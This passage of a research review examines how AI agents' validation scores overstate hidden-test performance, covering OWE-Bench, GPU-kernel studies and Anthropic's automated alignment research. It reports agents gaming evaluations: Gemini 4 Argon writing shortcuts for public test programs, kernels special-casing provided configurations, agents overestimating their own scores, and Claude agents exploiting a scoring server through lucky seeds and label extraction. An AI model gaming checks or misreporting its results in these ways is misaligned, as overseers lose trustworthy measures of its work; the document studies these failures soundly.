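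This comparison was possible for 21 tasks, five of them in machine learning. Four of the other tasks require a forecast or catalogue for the hidden cases, so there is nothing to run on the provided cases. For the remaining task, an attention engine, grading each submission on the provided workloads would have taken about 1.5 hours on an expensive GPU.

To compare tasks, Cole and colleagues rescale each raw reward r using the starting solution's reward b and an estimated ceiling c:

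normalized score = 100 × (r − b) / (c − b)

Results above 100 count as 100, and results below 0 count as 0, which hides part of the gap, as it did in FML-bench. A gap of 10 points is a tenth of the distance from the starting solution to the ceiling. That distance means different things on different tasks because some ceilings are exact, such as solving every chess puzzle, and others are estimates of what current technology allows.

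The first-named researchers all work at Mercor, which sells expert-made data to AI developers and so has a commercial interest in showing that agents still fail on cases that experts write. On its *APEX Benchmarks* page, which presents its other tests, Mercor advertises tasks built with its experts and invites visitors to work with the company. Mercor has released the OWE-Bench tasks and records of the agents' runs, so outsiders can check the results.

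How Mercor chose the tasks probably matters more. Reviewers rejected a task if a frontier agent's average score over three attempts got two thirds of the way from the starting solution to the ceiling. This filter favours tasks with large gaps because it keeps those with low hidden-test scores, whatever their validation scores.

### An average of 17.6 points

Across the 21 tasks, validation scores exceeded hidden-test scores by an average of 17.6 points, with a 95% interval of 16.0 to 19.3. The agents had predicted a gap of only 5.5 points. The interval is narrow because it applies only to these 21 tasks. Gaps varied so much between tasks, with a standard deviation of 22 points, that another 21 tasks of the same kind could easily have averaged 10 or 25. The median task had a gap of 10.3 points, and the four tasks with the largest gaps account for about 60% of the total.

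Two of those four tasks are designed to test transfer to new conditions. In one, agents develop a way to describe machine vibrations that should reveal faulty bearings on unseen machines. In the other, they fill in cloud-covered parts of satellite images of new regions. The gaps were 66.9 and 69.9 points. Without these two tasks, the average gap is 12 points.

The same two tasks also determine how the domains compare. The last column below recalculates each average from the gaps of the individual tasks:

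| Domain | Tasks | Average gap | Without the two transfer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical engineering | 5 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Machine learning | 5 | 15.2 | 2.3 |
| Software engineering | 8 | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| Scientific computing | 3 | 22.4 | −1.3 |

Scientific computing has the largest average gap only because the satellite task is one of its three. The bearing task similarly raises the machine learning average. The other machine learning gaps were 0.0 for a GPU program that speeds up a language model's attention step, 0.1 for the chess puzzles, 1.9 for training a small network that drafts text for a larger one, and 7.3 for teaching a small model to handle long documents. These gaps are about as small as the ones Bertran and colleagues found when agents saw only scores. Large gaps were common in software and in computer-aided design (CAD), where agents write programs that rebuild machine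 parts from drawings or scans.

### How the hidden cases differ from the provided ones

Cole and colleagues sorted the tasks by the relation between the two sets of cases. In nine tasks, both sets come from the same kind of source. In four, the provided cases include the correct answers, such as the true shape of each example part. In the remaining eight, the hidden cases differ by design. The medians and ranges here come from their gaps for individual tasks:

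| Provided cases | Tasks | Average gap | Median gap | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn like the hidden ones | 9 | 10.6 | 3.1 | 0.0 to 54.3 |
| Come with answers | 4 | 20.9 | 19.3 | 10.3 to 34.9 |
| Differ by design | 8 | 23.8 | 14.0 | −2.6 to 69.9 |

The averages rise as expected, but a few extreme tasks strongly influence them. Without the two transfer tasks, the average for cases that differ by design drops to 9.0, below the average for similar cases. The medians are a better guide, and they suggest that gaps are usually small for similar cases and larger for both other kinds. The group with answers has only four tasks, three of which are CAD tasks, so its large gaps could come from the nature of CAD work as much as from the answers.

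Five of the nine tasks with hidden cases similar to the provided ones had gaps of at most 3.1 points: chess, decode attention, draft-network training, simulating seismic waves and designing concrete buildings. Cole and colleagues compare these gaps with the small differences that Roelofs and colleagues found between Kaggle's public and private leaderboards. On these five tasks, hours of work against the same provided cases did little visible harm to how well the results carried over to the hidden cases.

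The bearing task's formula caps the reward at a target accuracy. Every submission reached that target on the provided machines and got the maximum validation score of 100. The average hidden-test score was 33.1, a gap of 66.9. The gap alone doesn't show whether the agents reached the cap with a sound general method or by memorizing the provided machines.

The largest gap among the nine tasks with similar cases is harder to explain. In that task, agents had to turn a record of changes to a PostgreSQL database into a shorter script with the same effect. They averaged about 74 on the provided records and 19 on the hidden ones, although both came from the same kind of source. The MicroPython task, in which agents had to produce a faster interpreter for a small version of Python, had a gap of 25.1 points.

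In both tasks, the solution is a program whose efficiency counts only if its output is correct, so one rare case that the agent never tried can reduce the score to zero. Of the 896 software attempts, 134 (15%) passed every check on the provided workloads but scored zero on the hidden ones. If their validation scores were typical of the software tasks, these attempts alone account for about 7 of the 20.1 points. The true figure is probably higher, because attempts that fail the provided checks lower the typical score.

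### Tests that the agents did not run

For each of seven tasks on which validation scores were a poor guide, Cole and colleagues examined all eight attempts by one model to see where it lost points. In five of the seven, the model's main failure was not testing on cases like the hidden ones. On the database-script task, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped about an hour early and stress-tested only patterns that its rules already covered. On a data-storage task, it never tested an unusually large first batch of a million rows at full size. GPT-6.1 Sol sped up individual MicroPython practice programs instead of the interpreter's core, then measured its progress on those same programs.

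In the other two failures, the agent made poor use of evidence it already had. Opus 5.5 trusted measurements that were too noisy to tell its program layouts apart, and on the satellite task it kept a neural network even after it had done worse on a new region. Each of these analyses covers a single model, so they show how attempts failed but not how common each failure is.

Extra checking can even widen the gap. Sol's programs for the two CAD tasks based on drawings and scans compared each part they built with the original drawing or scan and used the result to improve the part. When Cole and colleagues disabled this comparison in 16 of Sol's final programs, the validation reward fell by 0.469 and the hidden-test reward by 0.258. On the drawing task, the gap shrank from 0.45 to 0.14. The comparison had improved both rewards, but validation more, so the better programs had the larger gap.

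### Gemini 4 Argon

Thirteen of the 14 models had average gaps between 10.0 and 21.9 points. The other, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, had a gap of 35.1 points (95% interval 21.6 to 49.1). It ranked eighth on the hidden cases but would have ranked fifth on the provided ones. Otherwise, the models ranked in much the same order on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Claude Fable 5.2 came first on both, with a gap of 14.5 points.

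Argon's rise in rank comes mostly from CAD. It had the best validation score of any model on two of the three CAD tasks, but came seventh and eighth on their hidden parts. Its best program for the drawing task rebuilt two example parts perfectly. The program scored only 0.14 and 0.00 out of 1 on a hidden flange and bracket of the same general kinds, because it missed details absent from the examples. Without the CAD tasks, Argon would rise only from eighth to seventh, though its gap would still be the largest, at 29.9 points.

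Argon also had the highest rate of attempted cheating, at 11 of its 208 runs. In seven of these, it wrote shortcuts for particular functions in the public MicroPython programs, and all seven failed the hidden checks. Even if all 11 had scored 100 on the provided cases and 0 on the hidden ones, they would account for only about 6.5 of the 35 points in Argon's average gap, so most of the gap must come from ordinary attempts that fitted the provided cases too closely or failed to handle new ones. Cole and colleagues speculate that training that rewards passing visible tests could make some models do this, but they have not tested the idea.

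### Excess gap on the concrete buildings

Cole and colleagues warn that a raw gap is not evidence of overfitting. It can also come from harder hidden cases, a deliberate difference between the sets, answers the agent could see, differences in scoring, or noise. A reference solution can account for some of these causes, and Cole's team had one for the concrete-building task.

In this task, agents improve a procedure for sizing the reinforced-concrete frames of buildings 6 to 20 storeys high. A cheaper design earns a higher reward if it passes the structural checks. For six models, Cole and colleagues graded the validation and hidden-test buildings in one batch and compared the agents' gap with the gap for the best known designs for the same buildings. The agents' gap was larger by 0.107 reward, or 10.7 normalized points, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 18.7 points.

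About half of this excess was associated with building size, which counts for more in the hidden set. The agents' designs fell further behind the best-known designs as buildings changed in size, so part of the excess reflects the mix of buildings in each set. The assumption behind the excess gap fails here because the change in cases did not affect the agents and the reference equally. Based on this comparison, overfitting to particular buildings explains at most the other half, about 5 points, and the uncertainty in that figure is large.

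The raw gap on this task averaged 3.1 points over all 14 models, which placed it among the five tasks where development seemed to carry over well. If the six models had the same raw gap, the best-known designs must have scored about 8 points better on the hidden buildings than on the provided ones. The hidden set would then have been easier for a good design, which would have concealed most of the agents' excess gap. The difference may also come from the choice of models, since the weakest score close to zero on both sets and so have little gap.

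### Kernel speedups on new configurations

A program can do well on the provided cases by recognizing each one and handling it separately, without getting better at the task in general. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) looked for this in GPU kernels, the small programs that run heavy calculations on a graphics chip. Of 53 speedups that language models achieved on the provided configurations, 16 (30%) did not carry over to a new configuration.

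The experiment used 22 tasks for Apple chips. Ten are scientific calculations that *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026) introduced, and the other 12 are from cryptography. A configuration sets properties such as the problem size, number system or data distribution. Each task has three provided configurations and one held-out one, and the instructions call for a kernel that works for any of them.

The search is as simple as AIDE's greedy loop:

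1. The model (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5) receives the current kernel and its speed and correctness on each provided configuration.
2. It writes one revised kernel.
3. The program keeps the revision only if it gives correct results on all three configurations and its combined speed is higher.
4. After 10 to 15 rounds, the experimenter runs the final kernel on the held-out configuration.

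Nothing in the prompts encouraged the models to cheat. Gallego counted a run as a win if the final kernel was at least 1.05 times as fast as the starting kernel on the provided configurations. The run counted as a successful transfer if the final kernel was also correct and at least 1.05 times as fast on the held-out configuration. Because each speedup is relative to the starting kernel on the same configuration, the starting kernel serves as a reference solution.

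Most of the 16 failures were mild. Twelve of the kernels ran at 0.88 to 1.02 times the starting kernel's speed on the held-out configuration, so they would have made little difference to users there. Two were far slower, at 0.34 and 0.23 times, and two gave wrong results. Some kernels passed even though they lost much of their speedup. One by Opus 4.7 was 8.36 times as fast as the starting kernel on the provided data but only 1.18 times as fast on the held-out data.

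The 30% figure is based on 53 wins, so it is uncertain by at least 12 points in either direction. All the runs used one type of chip, and each model searched once per task. When Gallego repeated three of the Opus searches, one gave the same result, one again lost its speedup on the held-out configuration but with different code, and one no longer found a speedup.

### Gaming, overfitting and benign failure

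Gallego then assigned a cause to each failure, using a fixed list of rules:

| Cause | What the final kernel does | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming, through speed | Runs fast on the provided configurations and leaves the code for others slow | 9 |
| Gaming, through errors | Gives wrong results in code that the search never ran | 2 |
| Overfitting | Uses a general method that happens to suit the provided sizes or data | 3 |
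| Benign | Makes a real improvement that the held-out configuration has no room to show | 2 |

A kernel counts as gaming if its behaviour depends on which configuration it is running. In one case, every provided configuration had the same value for one parameter. Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for that value, which ran at 8.14 times the original speed, and left a general path for other values, which ran at 0.90 times the original speed. "Gaming" here describes the code, not the model's intentions. Programmers often optimize the common case, and the models explained in their answers that they were doing so. But the instructions had asked for general code, and a user with another configuration gets no benefit.

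An overfitted kernel contains no such special treatment. In one task, the provided data spread the work evenly, while the held-out data concentrated much of it in a few places. Gemini's method was 6.87 times as fast on the even data but only 1.02 times as fast on the uneven data. In a benign case, the starting kernel already ran at 97% of the hardware's limit on the held-out configuration, so no kernel could have been much faster. A reference solution can't correct for such a limit, which can be found only by examining the individual failure.

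The boundaries between these causes are not sharp. A language model graded the kernels and had to cite specific code or measurements for every verdict. A second language model, without seeing those grades, agreed on 15 of 21 kernels, and on 18 of 21 when judging only whether a failure was benign. Gallego considers the distinction between overfitting and benign failure the least certain, because small slowdowns can be either.

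The 30% figure may also exclude some gaming. Three task descriptions had revealed the held-out configuration by mistake, and four final kernels that count as successful transfers contained code written specifically for it. Gallego reran the three tasks with all three models, with and without the revealing text. Removing the text eliminated every special code path that depended on it, but the number of kernels that passed barely changed, from seven of nine to eight of nine. Most of the speedups would apparently have transferred without the leak.

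Gallego emphasizes one exception, in which GPT-5.5's held-out result fell from 2.31 times the original speed to 0.68 when the text was removed. This is weak evidence that the leak had hidden a failure, because each condition was run only once. On the same task, the other two models failed with the text and passed without it.

Three configurations are too few to protect a search statistically. Gallego proves a limit by the same kind of counting argument that Bertran and colleagues used. If a search receives k yes-or-no answers about N randomly drawn configurations, and B is the range of possible scores, then with probability 1 − β no kernel's measured score exceeds its true average by more than

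B √(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N))

For 10 answers, three configurations and β = 0.05, the limit is 1.33 B, which exceeds the whole range and so guarantees nothing. Reducing it to a tenth of the range would take about 530 configurations. The models in the experiment saw detailed speeds instead of yes-or-no answers, which weakens the guarantee further.

### Agent-made kernels working together

A kernel can also fail when the code around it changes. *FastKernels* (2026) tested this with 71 winning kernels that agents wrote for larger modules, which rely on smaller kernels for part of their work. When agent-made kernels also replaced the smaller ones, 26 of the 71 (37%) no longer gave correct results, including 13 of the 18 written by OpenAI's Codex. Some that still worked lost much of their speed. In the worst case, a module by Claude Code dropped from 30.3 to 7.2 times the speed of the production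 version.

This rate is not comparable with Gallego's 30%, which consists mostly of kernels that were correct but no faster, but the remedy fits the failures in OWE-Bench. When agents wrote the kernels in sequence so that they could optimize the combination, they produced 80 correct winners at the module level, compared with the 45 that survived when the parts were made separately.

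## Whether validation scores still pick the better solution, and whether agents foresee the gap

An agent can use validation scores to choose which solution to submit and to predict how well it will do on cases the agent has never seen. An error shared by all the scores makes the predictions wrong without changing the ranking. Cole and colleagues tested both uses on the 21 OWE-Bench tasks that have both validation and hidden-test scores. Validation scores ranked solutions fairly well on most tasks, but the agents expected their work to do far better on hidden cases than it did.

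### Choosing among eight attempts

For each of the 294 combinations of model and task, Cole and colleagues compared three ways of choosing one of the eight attempts. A random attempt averaged 25.8 points on the hidden test, the attempt with the highest validation score averaged 32.2, and the oracle's choice averaged 38.0. Choosing by validation score gained 6.4 points over a random attempt (95% interval 5.1 to 7.6), about half the oracle's gain.

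That share is probably an underestimate, because an oracle also picks attempts that were lucky on the hidden cases. Cole and colleagues checked this on the concrete-building task by grading the designs on 16 new buildings. The attempts with the best validation scores beat random ones by 10.1 points and the oracle's original choices by 3 points, so on this task the validation score was a better guide than one round of hidden grading.

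The share also has a simple interpretation. Write ρ for the correlation between validation and hidden-test scores among a model's attempts, σ for the standard deviation of the hidden-test scores, and m for the expected maximum of k draws in standard deviations (about 1.4 for eight). If both scores are normally distributed,

share of the oracle's gain = ρσm / (σm) = ρ

The number of attempts cancels out. Consistent with this, the measured share stayed between 52% and 57% for every number of attempts from two to eight. This suggests a typical correlation of about 0.5 between the two scores when one model repeats one task.

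Validation scores ranked the 14 models much more reliably, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Ranking models is easier because they differ so much. Their average hidden-test scores on the full benchmark ranged from 1.1 to 54.6. The ranking was less reliable for models with similar scores. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were within a point of one another on the hidden cases of these 21 tasks, and their order was different on the provided cases.

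An agent also has to choose within each run, because only the last version it submits counts. On six tasks, Cole and colleagues graded the earlier versions too, and the final one scored on average less than 2 points below the best. Choosing the version with the best validation score would have gained only 0.6 points. The average loss of less than 2 points looks small beside the medals that Toledo and colleagues' agents lost in their final choice, but Cole and colleagues compared only the versions an agent had chosen to submit, not every script in the search.

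### When the ranking fails

Validation scores were worst at ranking on the tasks with the largest gaps. Across the 21 tasks, the rank correlation between the size of the gap and the share of the oracle's gain was −0.81. Dividing the tasks into three groups of seven by the size of their gaps gives these averages, in points:

| Score gap | Gain from choosing by validation score | Gain from oracle selection | Share recovered |
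|---|---|---|---|
| −2.6 to 3.1 | 7.7 | 9.4 | 82% |
| 3.8 to 19.2 | 8.5 | 14.1 | 60% |
| 19.3 to 69.9 | 3.0 | 13.2 | 23% |

Validation scores can still rank solutions well when they are much higher than hidden-test scores. On the task of rebuilding machine parts from drawings, validation scores were 19.3 points too high on average, but choosing by them still recovered 68% of the oracle's gain. The ranking becomes less reliable when scores are inflated much more for some attempts than for others, or when many attempts reach the maximum score.

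The first problem appears in the eight software tasks, where about one in seven attempts passed every provided check but scored zero on the hidden workloads. Such an attempt can rank above a sound one. Choosing by validation score recovered only 34% of the oracle's gain on these tasks. On three of them, Gemini 4 Argon's attempt with the best validation score got zero on the hidden workloads.

The bearing task shows the second problem. Every validation score was at the maximum, so choosing by score was no better than choosing at random. Such ties may be common in software. In *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long coding tasks, every model could pass all the visible tests on every task. Those tests check features one at a time, while the hidden tests combine them, so the visible score can't distinguish a program whose features work together from one whose features conflict.

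Choosing by validation score worked much better on the machine learning tasks, except for the bearings task. On the other four, it recovered 92% of the oracle's gain. The attempts on these four tasks differed substantially in quality, and scores on the provided cases were accurate enough to distinguish them.

However, a small average gap does not guarantee a good ranking. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika et al., 2026) analyses a contest in which human teams improved agents for industrial maintenance. Teams changed how the agent planned its work in one track and how it carried out a fixed plan in the other. The organisers tested each team's best public submission on hidden scenarios about new kinds of equipment.

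| Track | Teams | Public score | Hidden score | Gap | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 20 | 54.0 | 42.7 | 11.3 | 0.69 |
| Execution | 13 | 54.6 | 53.2 | 1.4 | −0.13 |

The execution track had almost no average gap between public and hidden scores because rises and falls cancelled out. Its public leader fell from 72.7 to 45.5, while two teams rose from 45.5 to 63.6. Patel and colleagues conclude that the public execution scores carried no information about hidden performance, but their data are too weak to establish that. Each score is based on only 11 scenarios, so its standard error is about 15 points and the ranking is unreliable. The 13 teams also had only five different public scores. With so few teams, the true correlation between public and hidden scores could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5.

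### Two short runs or one long one

If validation scores can pick the better attempt, an agent might benefit from splitting its time between two attempts and submitting the better one. Cole and colleagues tested this with Opus 5.5 and Sol on five tasks, comparing one run at the full time limit with two runs at half the limit, of which they kept the one with the higher validation score. Each model repeated each arrangement 48 times per task, for 1,440 runs in total.

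The single full-length run scored 5.7 points higher (95% interval 4.2 to 7.2) than the better of two half-length runs as judged by validation score. One half-length run scored 9.7 points below a full-length run on average, and choosing between two recovered 4.0 of those points. A perfect choice between the two short runs would still have lost by 3.4 points, so better validation scores would not have been enough to make two short runs beat one long run.

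Splitting did worse by 12.7 points on teaching a small language model to handle long documents, 8.1 on designing an aircraft and 7.0 on the concrete buildings. The two strategies were practically tied on the satellite-image task and on a task about arranging the functions in a program file.

Lost working time is only part of the explanation. Opus read its deadline early and planned around it, and none of its 720 runs ran out of time. On the aircraft task, 38 of its 48 runs with an eight-hour limit finished within four hours. When Cole and colleagues told it that it had four hours, it stopped after a median of 1.1 hours and scored 14.3 points lower.

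Opus could therefore often have fitted two attempts into the eight hours if it had planned each one as an eight-hour job. Cole and colleagues did not test this, or splitting the time into more than two runs. In their other data on these five tasks, choosing the better of two full-length attempts by validation score gained about 4 points over a single attempt, which suggests that a second attempt is worth having when it doesn't shorten the first.

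### Forecasts from the run's log

To find out whether agents foresee the gap, Cole and colleagues asked for forecasts after the runs had ended:

1. They gave the model that had done the run the task instructions and the run's log, in a single call without tools.
2. The prompt pointed out the difference between provided and hidden cases and asked for the main risk.
3. The model forecast its score on the provided cases and its score on the hidden ones, with an 80% interval for the hidden score.

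The second step should have made the models more cautious, if it had any effect. All 14 models still overestimated their hidden-test scores, by an average of 21 points (95% interval 18 to 25). Each model's average ranged from 13 points for Beam 1.0 to 40 for Argon. The models' 80% intervals contained the true score in only 55% of runs. The score fell below the interval in 44% of runs and above it in about 1%. A well-calibrated forecaster would miss about equally often on each side.

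Underestimating the gap, which the models expected to be only 5.5 points, accounts for about 12 of the 21 points. The other 9 or so must come from overestimating the validation score itself, which some agents could not measure. But better knowledge of the validation score would not have solved the problem. On 14 tasks where the models' forecasts of their validation scores were within 5 points on average, they expected a gap of 7 points and the actual gap was 20. (Cole and colleagues chose these 14 tasks after seeing the results.)

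The models predicted larger gaps on the two tasks that test transfer to new machines or regions than on other tasks, but their predictions were only 15 to 18 points when the true gaps were 67 to 70. Before reading any forecasts, Cole and colleagues had decided that their claim that agents can't foresee the gap would pass if agents predicted less than half of it where it was largest. Agents predicted 27% of the gap on tasks whose hidden cases differed by design, so the claim passed there. They predicted 55% on tasks whose provided cases came with answers, so it narrowly failed there.

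Forecasts made from a log may differ from what an agent believed while it was working. Cole and colleagues therefore had Opus 5.5 search all the logs for the agents' own estimates of their hidden-test scores, without seeing the actual scores. Opus 5.5 found an estimate in 89% of runs, and these estimates were 25 points too high on average. Agents that knew their validation scores still overestimated their hidden-test scores by 18.5 points, on tasks where the gap between the two scores was 20.4 points, so they apparently expected the scores to be nearly the same. In half of the runs, the agent mentioned a risk that its work would not generalize, but the forecasts for those runs were just as inflated as the rest.

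The forecasts were still useful for ranking attempts. Choosing an attempt by its forecast recovered 41% of the oracle's gain, compared with 50% when choosing among the same attempts by validation score.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found similar optimism in software repair. Three models each tried to fix 100 problems from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from real code repositories. A second copy of the same model, which could not run code, then read each fix and estimated the chance that it was correct.

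| Model | Problems solved | Average estimate | Chance of rating a correct fix above a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 55% |

Guessing would give 50% in the last column, so these estimates were poor for ranking as well as for prediction. The forecasts in OWE-Bench ranked attempts better, possibly because an OWE-Bench log usually contains measured results, whereas the reviewers here saw only code.

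When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewers to look for bugs first, the estimates became more realistic. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this was only because every estimate dropped, by 11 points for correct fixes and 12 for wrong ones. Rescaling the original estimates with a standard statistical formula corrected them far better. For the other two models, the estimates fell more for wrong fixes than for correct ones, but the differences were not statistically significant.

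A similar correction to the OWE-Bench forecasts, such as subtracting 21 points from each, would remove the average error, but the forecast for any single task would still be unreliable because the gap varied so much from task to task.

### More checking

Cole and colleagues also tested whether agents could do better by checking their work more carefully. They took 192 finished solutions by Opus and Sol to the concrete-building and function-arranging tasks and gave each to two new runs of the same model, each lasting one more hour. One run was asked only to improve the solution. The other was told to compare each change with the existing solution on the provided cases, to hold some of those cases out where feasible, and to resubmit the original if nothing tested better.

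| Result after one more hour | Simple instruction | Instruction to validate |
|---|---|---|
| Resubmitted the original | 3% | 18% |
| Better on the hidden cases | 54% | 35% |
| Worse on the hidden cases | 25% | 23% |

The instruction to validate changed what the agents did, but their average hidden-test score differed by only −0.1 points (95% interval −1.8 to 1.7). The extra caution mostly prevented improvements. It did little to prevent harm because 80 of the 92 solutions that got worse on the hidden test had scores on the provided validation cases that held steady or rose. Grading noise explains some of this for the concrete buildings, but it can't explain it for the function-arranging task, where grading is exact and 28 of 34 harmful changes did not lower the validation score.

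*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also found that prompts changed how much agents tested without clearly changing how many problems they solved. On 500 problems from SWE-bench Verified, another set of real software issues, GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the problems without special instructions and solved 359. When prompted to write tests, it wrote new test files for nearly all the problems and again solved 359, including 27 that it had failed without the prompt.

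Gemini 3 Pro, given the same kind of prompt, solved 366 problems instead of 371. Chen and colleagues told two models not to write test files, and those models solved 13 and 9 fewer problems. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the experiment could not rule out a real loss of up to 6 percentage points from writing fewer tests. Each model ran only once per problem and condition, and the software versions differed in some comparisons.

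Cole and colleagues' explanation is that agents' checks resemble the cases the agents already have. Such checks can't reveal failures that occur only on other cases. The 80 harmful changes that passed validation fit this explanation, and so do the agents' own estimates, which were almost as inflated as the validation scores. Chen and colleagues' results are also compatible with it. More than half of the assertions in the agents' test files compared a result with one exact expected value, and an agent that has misunderstood the problem may write the same misunderstanding into that value.

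That doesn't make such checks useless: the comparison step in Sol's CAD programs raised their hidden-test scores even though it widened the gap.

The main weakness in the evidence is that the instruction to validate told agents to use the provided cases, so it tested only more checking of the same kind. Cole and colleagues did not ask agents to invent unfamiliar cases, tell them how the hidden cases would differ, or make them hold out a whole machine or region. Any of these might work better, but might also fail because an agent doesn't act on the evidence it finds, as when Opus kept the neural network on the satellite task.

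## Gaps in automated alignment research

Anthropic ran two experiments in 2026 in which Claude agents did alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. The agents invented training methods, tested them on small language models and built on those that scored best. Anthropic's researchers then tested the winning methods on datasets, benchmarks and models that the search had not used, and many of the gains carried over at least partly. But neither experiment measured the ordinary gap between validation and hidden-test scores, because neither tested a winning model on a fresh random sample from the same source as the validation data.

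A hidden test can differ from the validation data in several ways, and the two experiments covered different ones:

| What is new in the hidden test | April 2026 experiment | August 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Only the examples | Not measured | Not measured |
| The dataset or scenarios | Mathematics and code instead of chat | One held-out benchmark per failure |
| The kind of evaluation | Not measured | Audits by conversation |
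| The model being trained | One trial on Claude Sonnet 4 | Models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large |

### Learning from a weak teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision. A small model labels the training data, making many mistakes, and a larger model has to learn from those labels. The goal is for the larger model to get as close as possible to the accuracy it would reach with correct labels. The problem stands in for a future one, in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

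The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. In the main task, the student had to judge which of two chat responses was better. The measure of success was performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student with 64.6% accuracy has a PGR of 0.23, and a student with 79.4% accuracy has a PGR of 0.97.

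Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. They had more working time than the researchers and more freedom, since they could invent new methods and share results and code with one another.

### The data behind the 0.97

The agents never had the correct labels for the training or test examples. They could send their predictions to a server as often as they liked, and it returned the PGR on the test examples. Some of the test examples came from the same two datasets as the training data, and others from two different datasets.

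Wen and colleagues call this a held-out test set but acknowledge that unlimited scoring made it essentially a validation set. The 0.97 is therefore a validation score. They report no score for the winning method on chat examples the server had not already used, so the size of its score gap is unknown.

Ordinary luck probably explains only a small part of the agents' lead. Suppose the test had 1,000 examples, the student's accuracy was near 80%, and the teacher was 20 points below the ceiling. The best of 1,000 unrelated, equally good models would score about 4 points too high, which is 0.2 of PGR, while the agents led the researchers by 0.74. With a smaller test set or a teacher closer to the ceiling, luck could explain more, and so could adaptive overfitting.

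### Mathematics, code and Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues then applied two of the agents' methods from the chat task to judging whether mathematical answers and computer programs were correct. They could tune the methods' settings but not add or remove parts. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, while the second reached 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code.

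The fall from 0.97 to 0.47 differs from a Kaggle score gap, which compares one finished solution on two sets of data. The researchers trained the student again for each task, with new labels and settings, so they were comparing different solutions made with the same method.

The scale of PGR also varies between tasks, because it depends on the accuracy gap between the teacher and the ceiling. Losing 2 points of accuracy lowers PGR by 0.10 when that gap is 20 points, but by 0.40 when it is 5 points. The same PGR on two tasks can therefore correspond to very different changes in accuracy.

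A method can also fail on a new task for reasons unrelated to overfitting. The second method relied heavily on the answers the student gave before any training, which were much weaker on code than on mathematics. The method could still have worked well for chat.

The 0.94 on mathematics is still useful evidence that the 0.97 reflects more than fitting to the chat test examples. A method that had only fitted those examples would be unlikely to do so well on mathematics. Some selection may have raised the 0.94 too, since Wen and colleagues don't say which data they used to tune the settings.

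Results were weaker on a production model. Wen and colleagues applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and a dataset of preferences about helpful chat responses. The held-out score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method relies on clear preferences in the untrained model to correct the teacher's labels, and Sonnet 4's measured preferences were too weak for this. Wen and colleagues suspect their measurement was poor, because they tried only one simple way of asking the model.

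The two accounts of this trial differ on which method it tested. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues' technical post identifies it as one with a PGR of 0.78 on chat, well below the record of 0.97. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the winning method's effect vanished in production. If the technical post is right, nobody has reported a production trial of the winning method.

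Even for the method that Wen and colleagues did try, the trial doesn't show how large the drop was. They report no PGR for Sonnet 4, so the difference from 0.78 can't be calculated, and the dataset, model and training system all changed together.

### Gaming the PGR

The agents found many ways to raise their PGR without solving the problem that none of the researchers had predicted. Some exploited patterns in the data. On mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so an agent could choose it and ignore the teacher. On code, agents worked out which language model had probably written each program and how often that model's programs were correct. They also ran programs against their own tests.

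A hidden test might not have exposed these shortcuts. Wen and colleagues held out harder or different questions for mathematics and code, and the shortcuts worked on those too. The gap between validation and hidden-test scores would be small, as it is when answers leak on Kaggle-style tasks.

Agents used other tricks to exploit the scoring server. They trained models with many random seeds, kept the model with the luckiest seed and used it to train the next generation. They also deduced the labels of individual test examples by comparing the scores of nearly identical submissions, much as Blum and Hardt's attack extracts information from a leaderboard.

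The researchers patched the environment several times, but the agents found new tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and still gamed the score. Wen and colleagues therefore used the chat task for the search, since it was the hardest of the three to game, and kept mathematics and code for testing. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified the gamed entries. Unnecessary extra seeds are harder to detect than a program that ignores the teacher.

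The submission format probably mattered as well. The agents submitted lists of predictions, so they could change one prediction and see how the score changed. Bertran and colleagues' explorers submitted trained models, which Anthropic's second experiment also required. Retraining a model usually changes many predictions at once, which makes it much harder to infer a single label from the score.

### Ten alignment failures

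In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen (not the Chen who studied agents' tests), Wen and Kirchner had agents try to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each kind, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each method they devised could train the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and could not use benchmark data or train on a stronger model's answers.

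The agents knew which three to five benchmarks would score their work, although some of these were parts of the same benchmark. They saw their score on each but never the test examples. Their instructions also mentioned that another benchmark would retest the results, without naming it.

For each visible benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the available improvement, or headroom, that a method achieved:

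headroom closed = (score − untrained model's score) / (1 − untrained model's score)

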